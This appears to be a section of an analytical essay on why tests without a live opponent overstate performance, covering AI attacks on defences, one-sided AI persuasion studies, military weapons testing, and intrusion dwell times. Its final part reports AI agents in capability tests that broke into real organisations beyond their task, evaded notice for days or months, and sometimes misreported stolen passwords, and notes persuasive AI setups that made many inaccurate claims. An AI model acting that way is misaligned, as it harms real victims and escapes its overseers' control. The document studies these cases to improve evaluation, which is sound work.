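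Claims that a search would take too much computation have also often been wrong. One of the 2018 defences randomly resized and shifted each picture, and its designers had dismissed an attack on all the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the average over a sample of those choices and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The search may soon need much less human skill too. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that tailored attacks could not be automated. By March 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested had a 21% success rate at attacking real defences, and that result is already old for AI agents. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents attacked and defended robot software over eight rounds, revising their methods in sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the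 attackers began to target the new defences themselves.

A system's average performance depends on what share of its opponents are tailored to beat it. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but only 3% of those who know the ring attack. If 1% of opponents know it, KataGo still wins 99% of its games. If half of them know it, KataGo wins about 52%. A tournament against ordinary players doesn't measure how many opponents know the attack now or how many will learn it after somebody publishes it.

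For a security system, the share of attackers defeated can mislead, because attackers decide how often to try. Imagine that 100 people attack a chatbot's filter. Ninety-nine send ten requests each, fail every time and give up. One finds a trick that works and uses it for 1,000 requests. The filter stopped 99% of the attackers but let through about half of the harmful requests.

The reply therefore supports claims about opponents like those in the test, such as "KataGo beats professionals who play normally" and "this filter blocks most of the attacks now in circulation". These claims are useful when, for example, choosing a practice partner or deciding whether a cheap filter is worth installing. The reply also supports rankings of systems against such opponents, but Slumbot and Act1 show that the order may change against a tailored opponent.

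It doesn't justify claims that a system is secure, robust or unbeatable, because those claims cover opponents who do search for attacks. It also doesn't help much with a system that anyone can download and study, or one valuable enough that somebody would pay for the search. In these cases the relevant score is the one against the best tailored attack found so far, and even that may be too high.

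## Persuasion tests in which nobody argues the other side

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a participant talks to an AI that argues for one position, and nobody argues for the other. The image classifiers and Go programs, by contrast, faced an opponent, though an outdated one.

### How the experiments work

Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. Some of them then chat with an AI instructed to persuade them, or read a message it wrote. The others, the control group, chat about something unrelated or do nothing. Then everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

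The control group matters because ratings change even when nobody argues. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. In many of these experiments, the AI argues against the participant's first answer, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count that drift as persuasion.

The result estimates how much one conversation, added to everything else the participant hears, changes the average rating. It doesn't show what share of people changed their minds, because an average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The result also doesn't estimate how far people would move if somebody argued against the AI.

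Researchers often compare persuaders without having anyone argue the other side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from four companies, with a control group that watched a video on an unrelated topic. Even experiments that include both sides usually give each participant only one. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans each talked to only one chatbot, favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Smithsonian magazine reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

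### The *Science* study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports one of the largest such experiments, which AISI carried out with several universities. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models, across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move them by 15.9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

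AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* examines what makes conversational AI effective. A one-sided test can answer that for real campaigns only if the methods that work best unopposed also work best against a rival. They may not, because a rival could challenge inaccurate claims, and the most persuasive setups made more of them. Those setups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, for the average setup.

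Nobody in the experiment pointed out the errors, so they didn't hurt the AI's results, just as noisy scanning doesn't hurt a hacking agent's results on an unwatched network. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it did not become more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the AI persuades. A rival who exposed the errors might reduce persuasion most in the setups that scored highest.

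### Beating experts without meeting them

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They moved attitudes by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

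The AI and the debaters argued for the same positions in separate conversations, not against each other as the title suggests. The experiment is strong evidence that AI is better at one-sided persuasion by text, but it doesn't show who would win if the two argued against each other in front of the same person.

A direct contest could favour either the AI or the human debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. A human rival could not answer 37 claims in a few minutes, so the AI's lead might grow. But the rival would need to refute only a few of them to make the AI look unreliable. Participants rarely did this themselves, and their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

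The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Some participants will have heard opposing arguments in the meantime, but they also had time to forget the conversation, so the drop can't measure the effect a rival would have.

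### Cancelling and weakening

A rival message can cancel a persuader's effect or only weaken it, and people often confuse these two outcomes. Suppose campaign A wants voters to support a new tax and campaign B wants them to oppose it. The table gives average support for the tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, in two invented groups of voters, those who have heard little about the tax and those who have already heard both sides many times.

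| Who talks to the voters | Voters who have heard little | Voters who have heard both sides often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 60 | 51 |
| B only | 40 | 49 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

When both campaigns talk to the voters, the net shift is zero in either group. Among voters who have heard little, each campaign still has its full effect, and the two effects cancel out. If A stopped while B continued, support would fall from 50 to 40, so A is worth 10 points to its side. Among voters who have heard both sides often, A is worth only one point, because earlier arguments have weakened the effect of both campaigns.

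An experimenter can see this difference only by removing one side's message and leaving the other in place. Comparing voters who heard both campaigns with voters who heard neither would not reveal it.

A rebuttal can weaken one message and strengthen the other. Suppose that, among voters who have heard little, B answers A's arguments so well that support ends at 44 after both messages. A then adds 4 points among voters who have heard B (44 − 40), instead of 10 among those who haven't. B takes away 16 points among voters who have heard A (60 − 44), instead of 10 among those who haven't. Any drop in A's effect is matched by an equal rise in B's, so two opposing messages can't both weaken each other in this sense. If both sides have become less persuasive, the cause must be something else, such as earlier arguments, party loyalty or a warning.

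A persuader's response loss also depends on this distinction. Cancellation removes all 10 of A's points if success means moving support from where it would have been with no campaign at all, but removes none if success means the difference A makes to its own side. A forecaster needs the net shift in the vote, while a campaign deciding whether to pay for an AI persuader needs to know how much support it would lose without one.

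As a rough example, suppose a voter talked to the AI and then to a debater who argued the opposite position. If the AI's 12.9-point effect and the debater's 8.3-point effect simply added up, the voter would end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's side. Using the AI would still make a 12.9-point difference, because without it the voter would have moved 8.3 points toward the debater's side.

### What happens in election campaigns

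Political scientists studied competing messages long before chatbots. Much of this work is about framing, which means drawing attention to one aspect of an issue, such as presenting a protest as a question of free speech rather than public safety. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman published a theory of how people form opinions when political leaders offer rival frames. Druckman had argued that hearing both sides limits framing effects and often eliminates them, because people then have in mind all the considerations they find relevant. But if people who heard two opposing frames show no net effect, the frames may only have cancelled each other out.

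Field experiments in real campaigns can separate the two explanations. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies with nine door-to-door canvassing studies of their own to test whether mail, calls, visits and advertising changed which candidate Americans preferred. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about 1 voter in 800.

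The same methods often worked earlier in the year, but the effect didn't last. Canvassing in Ohio in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters closer to election day, the difference had disappeared. In state legislative races, mailers sent months ahead raised support by three points, but the same mailers had no clear effect when sent near the election.

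Kalla and Broockman point out that their results can't be explained by the two campaigns cancelling each other out, a traditional explanation for such small effects, because most of the experiments assigned individual voters at random. The opposing campaign didn't know which voters the canvassers had visited, so it reached visited and unvisited voters alike. If canvassing raised support by ten points and the other side's advertising lowered it by ten among everybody, the visited voters would still be ten points ahead of the others. Near election day, the two groups hardly differed, so the contact itself had little effect, as in the right-hand column of the table.

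It is less clear that rival arguments were the cause. Campaign contact still moved votes in ballot measures, by about three points on average, and there were signs of an effect in primaries too. Nearly all of these contests were competitive, but none offered a choice between party labels, so Kalla and Broockman conclude that competition alone doesn't remove persuasive effects. In general elections, most voters follow their party, and by election day they have usually absorbed the information they want to keep. The experiments also measured the effect of a single contact, and many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign.

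These results are a reason not to use a one-sided experiment to predict an election, but they don't show that AI persuasion would also fall to zero. Most of the large AI experiments concern policies rather than candidates, so ballot measures are a closer comparison. An AI can also give a voter far more information than a leaflet can, and new information sometimes works even late in a campaign. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group wrote to voters who supported abortion rights, many of whom didn't know that their senator didn't consistently do so. The letters moved votes by about four points. An AI that makes dozens of claims in one conversation may be more likely to tell the voter something new.

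### Warnings, and the missing experiment

The best evidence on how to weaken an AI persuader comes from tests of warnings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with the AI, some participants read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In one experiment, a third group also learned which way the AI would argue. Overall, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people the direction made no significant difference.

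The warning weakened the AI's effect by roughly half. It did not cancel the effect with opposing persuasion, because it took no side on the issue. The size of the reduction is uncertain. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed about 2 points, while attitudes in the control group changed by about 8. This suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, although the two averages weight the topics differently. The 8 points also include any drift that would have happened without persuasion. A warning may not affect that drift, so the true reduction in persuasion could be larger than either figure.

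The AI in these experiments had no chance to adapt to the warning. A persuader that knew about the warning might begin by admitting its own bias, or by offering a balanced summary to win back trust. Because the warning is fixed, it can't be changed to counter such moves, whereas a live rival could respond to them.

**There is very little evidence on AI persuaders facing a live rival.** The nearest experiment is *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), in which 480 people in Japan talked with an AI persuader. A second AI agent, Yuu, was told to counter the persuader's latest remark. But the experiment was designed to make the persuasion more effective through conformity, people's tendency to go along with others. Yuu was therefore a poor stand-in for a rival campaign, which would not let itself be won over.

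AI safety researchers have also had two models debate in front of a human judge. They have mainly measured whether the judge reaches the right answer, rather than how far each model moves opinion on a question where people disagree about values. No published experiment appears to have had persuasive AIs argue opposing sides to the same voters and compared those voters with others who heard only one AI or neither.

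Until someone runs that experiment, the 9.4-point shift in the *Science* study is evidence that the AI was persuasive in the tested conditions, but it can't be used to forecast a contested campaign. If both sides used equally persuasive AIs and the effects added up, the net shift would be zero, and neither side could safely give up its AI. If only one side had such an AI, or if one side reached many more voters with its AI, the net shift could be large even if the other side argued back.

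## What weapons testing learned from scripted opponents

Armed forces had to judge weapons without a real enemy long before anyone tested AI persuaders or hacking agents. The US military uses two kinds of test. A *developmental test* shows whether a weapon works as its designers intended, for example whether a missile flies as far as the contract requires. An *operational test* shows whether troops could use it successfully in realistic combat, against the weapons and tactics of a likely enemy. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, describes this as the difference between meeting technical specifications and being useful in combat.

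The people who develop a weapon want it to pass its tests, so in 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational testing. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed in tests, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) recounts in a letter to the defence secretary. DOT&E's director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

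Even with real crews, an operational test may be uncontested. For example, the target may fly a fixed course at a time the crews know in advance.

### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, or GMD, is the only system the US has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a small "kill vehicle" that has to find the incoming warhead in space and collide with it.

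The hardest part of interception is telling the warhead from everything else. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is almost no air to slow it down. The kill vehicle's own sensors first detect the objects about a minute before impact, as points of light.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports 11 successful intercepts in 20 tests since 1999. That is a success rate of 55%, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 77%. The true rate for the newest interceptors could be higher than 55%, because the count includes failures of older designs. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) reports a higher success rate, with 86 hits in 105 attempts, but most of those attempts tested other systems built to stop shorter-range missiles.

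The testers made the task easier in several ways. In every successful test, they chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no flight test had included complex countermeasures, such as realistic decoys combined with deliberate target movements. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles attacking at once.

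An attacker responds to a missile defence years before launch, by studying it and designing decoys to defeat it. The missile itself doesn't react to the interceptor during its half-hour flight. A contested test would therefore need a separate team to choose the decoys and the launch time without telling the interceptor's programmers. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, similarly recommended that outside laboratories with full inside knowledge of the programme play the enemy, as a *red team*. This resembles Athalye and colleagues' rule that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how a defence works.

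The programme's defenders say its tests are realistic enough. After the first successful intercept of an intercontinental-class target, the agency's director said the test replicated a real threat, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The agency also disputed the first edition of the physicists' study, as Breaking Defense (2022) reported. The best support for its position is DOT&E's 2024 conclusion that GMD had demonstrated it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided it could use all its planned sensors and command systems.

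That conclusion is compatible with the physicists' criticism, because both sides can accept that GMD sometimes hits a target accompanied by simple decoys. They mainly disagree about whether North Korea would use better ones. US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with confusing debris. What it has fitted to its missiles is not public, so more tests against simple decoys wouldn't settle the argument.

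Firing more interceptors doesn't solve the problem either. Operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If each had an independent 55% chance of a hit, all four would miss only 4% of the time. But a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the other three, so the chances are not independent. At four interceptors per object, the whole stock covers only 11 objects, so one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use it up.

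Harder tests cost $200 million to $300 million each, and failing one is embarrassing. The agency also says its tests help discourage other countries from acquiring missiles by showing that the US can defeat those missiles, which gives it a reason to prefer tests it expects to pass.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military held an exercise called Millennium Challenge to assess a new way of fighting, "rapid decisive operations". According to U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, alongside simulated forces. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. Blue played the US force, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy. Beforehand, the head of Joint Forces Command told reporters that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win, according to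 an *Army Times* article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

Van Riper wrote his own account that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), and the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024. Red knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so it sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights instead of radio to direct aircraft before take-off. On 26 July it rehearsed an attack with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. The next day, facing an ultimatum and seeing more Blue ships enter the Gulf, Red struck first with missiles, aircraft and ships.

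A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

The controllers also restricted what Red could do. Van Riper recorded their reasons and rated how much each restriction would affect the assessment of Blue's concepts.

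| What the controllers did | Reason they gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped Red from starting major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| Stopped Red from attacking Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders before the exercise began | Moderate |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | This did not fit the enemy commander's character; later, the exercise's secrecy level was too low for Blue's response | Significant |
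| Took over command of Red's forces from 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |
| Told Red to script the surrender of two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate |

After 29 July, the controllers ordered Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and take the expected strikes. If that failed to clear a path for Blue, they planned to turn the units off. When Blue couldn't find Red's commanding general, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

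Van Riper had commanded the side that the controllers overruled, so he was not a neutral witness. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that Joint Forces Command's own review acknowledged that the command had constrained free play to produce a Blue win. The command's final report still called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far.

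Some of the controllers' reasons were sensible. They couldn't keep thousands of troops waiting just because a simulated fleet had sunk, and the troops could still practise landings after a restart. The mistake was to treat what happened after the restart as evidence that Blue's way of fighting worked. **If a test begins with a free opponent and ends with a scripted one, only the results from before the change are evidence about a contested fight.** Restarting would have done less harm if the final assessment had counted Red's first strike as a result in its own right.

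Even the early results had flaws. The simulation prevented some of Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, although correcting this saved only one cruiser. Blue also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had at the date of the scenario. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from the interceptors' success.

### A guided shell under jamming

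The war in Ukraine shows how a weapon can lose accuracy when a real enemy adapts. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself with GPS, and Russian forces learned to jam the signal. The Kyiv Post, drawing on Ukrainian reports seen by US newspapers, gives a hit rate of 55% in January 2023 and 6% in August. That drop raised the number of shells a gun crew needed per hit from about two to about 17. Ukraine stopped using the shells, according to The Japan Times (2024).

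The reports cover nearly 3,000 shells, but the data for the later months were incomplete. Ukraine's counteroffensive was also under way by August, so changes in targets or firing conditions may account for part of the fall. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, described a much faster decline. He told Congress that the rate dropped from 70% to 6% after six weeks, according to a quotation on the blog Isegoria (2024). He also said that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The two accounts give the same cause and final figure but different speeds, and the speed is important for deciding how long a test result will remain useful.

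These figures come from combat rather than tests, and Excalibur is neither a drone nor an AI system. There seem to be no comparable public figures for an AI-guided weapon that was tested without jamming and later used under jamming. Excalibur is still a useful warning for such systems, because a measurement that was accurate in January would have been badly wrong by August.

### What testers now require

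The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, said that testing would ensure that these weapons worked as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), adds that these adversaries are "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the glossary lists some countermeasures as possible causes of failure, including jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals).

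The addition makes it harder to pass off a passive target as an adaptive adversary. But someone still has to decide which countermeasures are realistic and practicable, and the dispute over North Korean decoys shows how much can depend on that judgement. The 2023 version also requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work, whereas the earlier version required it to "ensure" this. Scharre (2023), a specialist on autonomous weapons, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more achievable, because no amount of testing can guarantee success against an enemy who is still adapting.

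Cyber testers separate finding a weapon's flaws from measuring how much harm an attacker could do with them in a contest, two tasks that a single test could easily confuse. In a *cooperative assessment*, they work openly with the people responsible for the weapon to find as many weaknesses as they can, with no opponent in the way. In an *adversarial assessment*, a red team attacks as an enemy would, and the testers see whether the weapon's users can detect the attack and keep working. A new anti-ship missile, LRASM, had its cooperative assessment in May 2025, with an adversarial one to follow, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Not every weapon gets both. For a new airborne jammer, DOT&E relied on developmental cyber tests and an analysis of supply-chain security.

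DOT&E also reports the limits of each weapon's tests, and AI evaluators could do the same. It notes that the Navy's LRASM firings had taken place under "benign" environmental and threat conditions, with simulations covering more realistic ones. A later test, in which aircraft fired seven missiles at a moving target at sea, was more demanding. For the jammer, DOT&E says that outdoor test ranges could not reproduce dense enough radio and radar signals or the most advanced enemy systems. It therefore concludes only that the jammer is at least as effective as the old one "against the threats tested". For the MQ-4C, a naval surveillance drone, it says that effectiveness is unknown in the main mission, intercepting signals.

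These statements narrow the claim but don't stop anyone from using the weapon. The Navy had already sent the jammer to five squadrons. It had also fielded several versions of the drone's software without operational tests of their effectiveness.

Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but only if it represents the enemy well. For GMD, the Missile Defense Agency developed its own models of enemy missiles, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. An agency that models both sides can repeat the mistake of choosing its own decoys.

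### Fewer testers and hidden reports

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. According to Military Times (2025), he said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to Warren's office, which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a smaller cut, from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

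In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), remaining staff say they must oversee more weapons, or weapons in fields they don't know well. They told the auditors that this raises the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so it has fewer people who can judge a test involving jamming.

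The Warren letter counts a drop from 265 to 173 in the number of weapons under DOT&E's oversight. Staff gave GAO several reasons, including cancelled and merged programmes, so the cuts did not cause every removal. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce or abolish the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Involving operational testers earlier could expose weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix. But it could also lead evaluators to combine results from passive targets with results from contested tests, unless they record what the opponent could do in each test.

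On 30 July 2026, DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports (The Straits Times, *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports*, 2026), so outsiders can no longer easily check them. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. POGO has posted copies of the reports.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a list of threats that nobody has tested a weapon against is useful to an enemy. But DOT&E already had a way to address this with the jammer, publishing the general limits of its tests and putting the full assessment in a classified report. The law also requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no controls on distribution.

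## Finding out how much opposition real targets offer

An uncontested test is misleading only to the extent that a real opponent would have responded. Armed forces often have to guess how an enemy would respond, but anyone judging a hacking test can look at what security staff did during past break-ins.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on *dwell time*, the time between an intruder's entry and when the victim learns of it. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the company's investigations during 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives spies a way back in, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so by the time the victim discovers such an intrusion, the record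 of how the intruder got in is usually gone.

A competitor, Sophos (2026), reports a median of only three days.

Dwell time does not measure how quickly defenders react, because it ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, even if the intruder tells them. Mandiant found that the victim's own staff noticed first in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the intruder told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, the intruder told the victim first in 44%. If a criminal finishes the attack in two days and then sends a ransom note, the case is recorded as a dwell time of two days, although no defender did anything.

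Intruders spread much faster than victims notice them. CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. The average necessarily leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including any that defenders stopped on the first.

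### Attacks that take hours

AI agents can finish well within these dwell times. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, and the fastest undefended run on the company range took just over four hours. Criminals using Claude have been about as quick against real targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one breach in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and another in which they had full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

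Under the earlier race calculation, a 42.6-hour attack has a 92% chance of finishing unnoticed if the median is 14 days, and a 66% chance if it is three days. A four-hour attack has at least a 96% chance in either case. The attacker would often have even longer, because defenders still have to remove an intruder after noticing one.

However, these figures mostly describe human intruders. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. A spy who stays for 122 days takes care to be quiet, whereas the AI attackers in the range tests were noisy. Where somebody reads the alerts, current agents would probably be noticed sooner than the medians suggest.

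### The intrusions nobody counted

Incident-response figures cover only detected intrusions at organisations that called for help or already paid for it. They leave out intrusions that nobody found, which would raise the median, and those that a company's own staff handled quietly, which would lower it.

An investigator who sees 300 of 1,000 intrusions, and finds a median dwell time of two weeks among those 300, would publish that figure whatever happened in the other 700. If the victims' staff stopped 600 of the others within an hour and 100 were never found, the median for all 1,000 would be under an hour. If staff stopped only 100 and the other 600 were never found, more than half of all the intruders would still be undetected.

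Sophos's median depends heavily on which cases are included. Among its 2024 cases, the median was one day for customers whose networks it monitored and seven days for those who called it in to investigate, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*. Adding the monitored customers to the sample lowered the overall median from four days to two, SecurityBrief UK reports. The 2026 edition describes a three-day median as a decline, although the previous edition reported two days, so the series can't be read as a trend.

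The gap between one day and seven is some evidence that monitoring works, but customers who pay for monitoring may take better care of their networks in other ways. Sophos also sells the monitoring service, and all three companies profit when readers worry about intruders. Their customers also differ. Just over half of the organisations that needed help from Sophos had 250 employees or fewer, while high-tech and financial companies were the most frequent targets in Mandiant's cases.

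An evaluator with a particular group of targets in mind therefore needs two numbers that the published medians don't supply. One is w, the share of those targets where anybody is watching. The other is f, the chance that the attack finishes before the watchers shut it out. If m is the success rate without defenders, the rate against the whole group is roughly

m × [(1 − w) + w × f].

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of undefended attempts and needs 42.6 hours. If watched targets take a median of one day to shut it out, f is 29%. In a group where 30% of targets are watched, the agent would succeed about 47% of the time, so the uncontested figure is 13 points too high. If 90% were watched, it would succeed about 22% of the time. The values of w are invented, and the formula assumes that the test network's fixed defences resemble those of the real targets. The example still shows that w can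 matter as much as the agent's skill, and an evaluator could estimate w with a survey.

### When AI agents met real defenders

A few incidents give more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that Anthropic considers sponsored by the Chinese state, in which Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The other incidents all began as capability tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face described the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI later published a technical report. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test that same month in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins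 by Claude models that were supposed to be attacking simulated companies.

| Incident | Who noticed | After how long | What stopped it | What fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days | A handful of about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | After a weekend | Hugging Face removed the intruder's foothold and revoked stolen credentials | Part of the one main target |
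| AISI's test | AISI's general security monitoring | Three days after the activity began | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | No target of the most serious attempts |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, reviewing past runs | Up to several months | Nobody at the two victims Anthropic could reach | Three organisations |

The espionage campaign had a success rate of perhaps one in six, but it isn't clear that it was a contested test, because Anthropic doesn't say whether any target noticed the attack on its own. Claude also sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. The failures could therefore be due to fixed defences, alert staff, Claude's mistakes or Anthropic's bans. Capability tests usually leave out bans, which are a kind of opposition, and an attacker can avoid them by running an openly available model on private hardware.

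The Hugging Face case provides more evidence about live defenders. According to Fortune (2026), the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Each failure was a chance for someone to notice the attack, a risk the agents would not have faced on an unwatched network. Even so, OpenAI reports that by the end the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

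According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. This small loss is weak evidence of good defence, because the agents were looking for answers to their test and the five datasets appear to be connected with it. A thief with the same access might have taken much more.

OpenAI was also in a position to stop the agents, but an organisation can receive an alert from its monitoring and still offer no opposition at that point. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the run. The alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI made the connection the next day.

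AISI's quick response could give an exaggerated impression of how much opposition the agents faced. AISI contained the incident about an hour after the alert on 28 July, but the agents had been active since 25 July, so an attacker who needed two days would have finished before the alert. The most serious attempt failed because an outside maintainer of a piece of public software refused the agent's malicious change, not because of AISI's monitoring. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents overstepped their task in 10 of 122 runs, but that figure counts how often they tried rather than how often they succeeded.

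### Are most targets effectively undefended?

One view is that uncontested results describe real networks well because so many are poorly watched. The best evidence is Anthropic's three break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. When Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

Two out of two is a tiny, non-random sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 100%. In one run the agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real, so we can't tell how many of the others it could have breached. OpenAI (2026) describes one of its models breaching a real website during a test by Irregular. The victim may be the same as in one of Anthropic's incidents, which also arose from Irregular's tests.

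Still, the scan shows why the average standard of defence matters little to some attackers. A criminal who will take any victim needs only the weakest of 9,000 targets, which is unlikely to have staff watching its alerts at night. A bank with an excellent security team can also lose data through a supplier that has no security team. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

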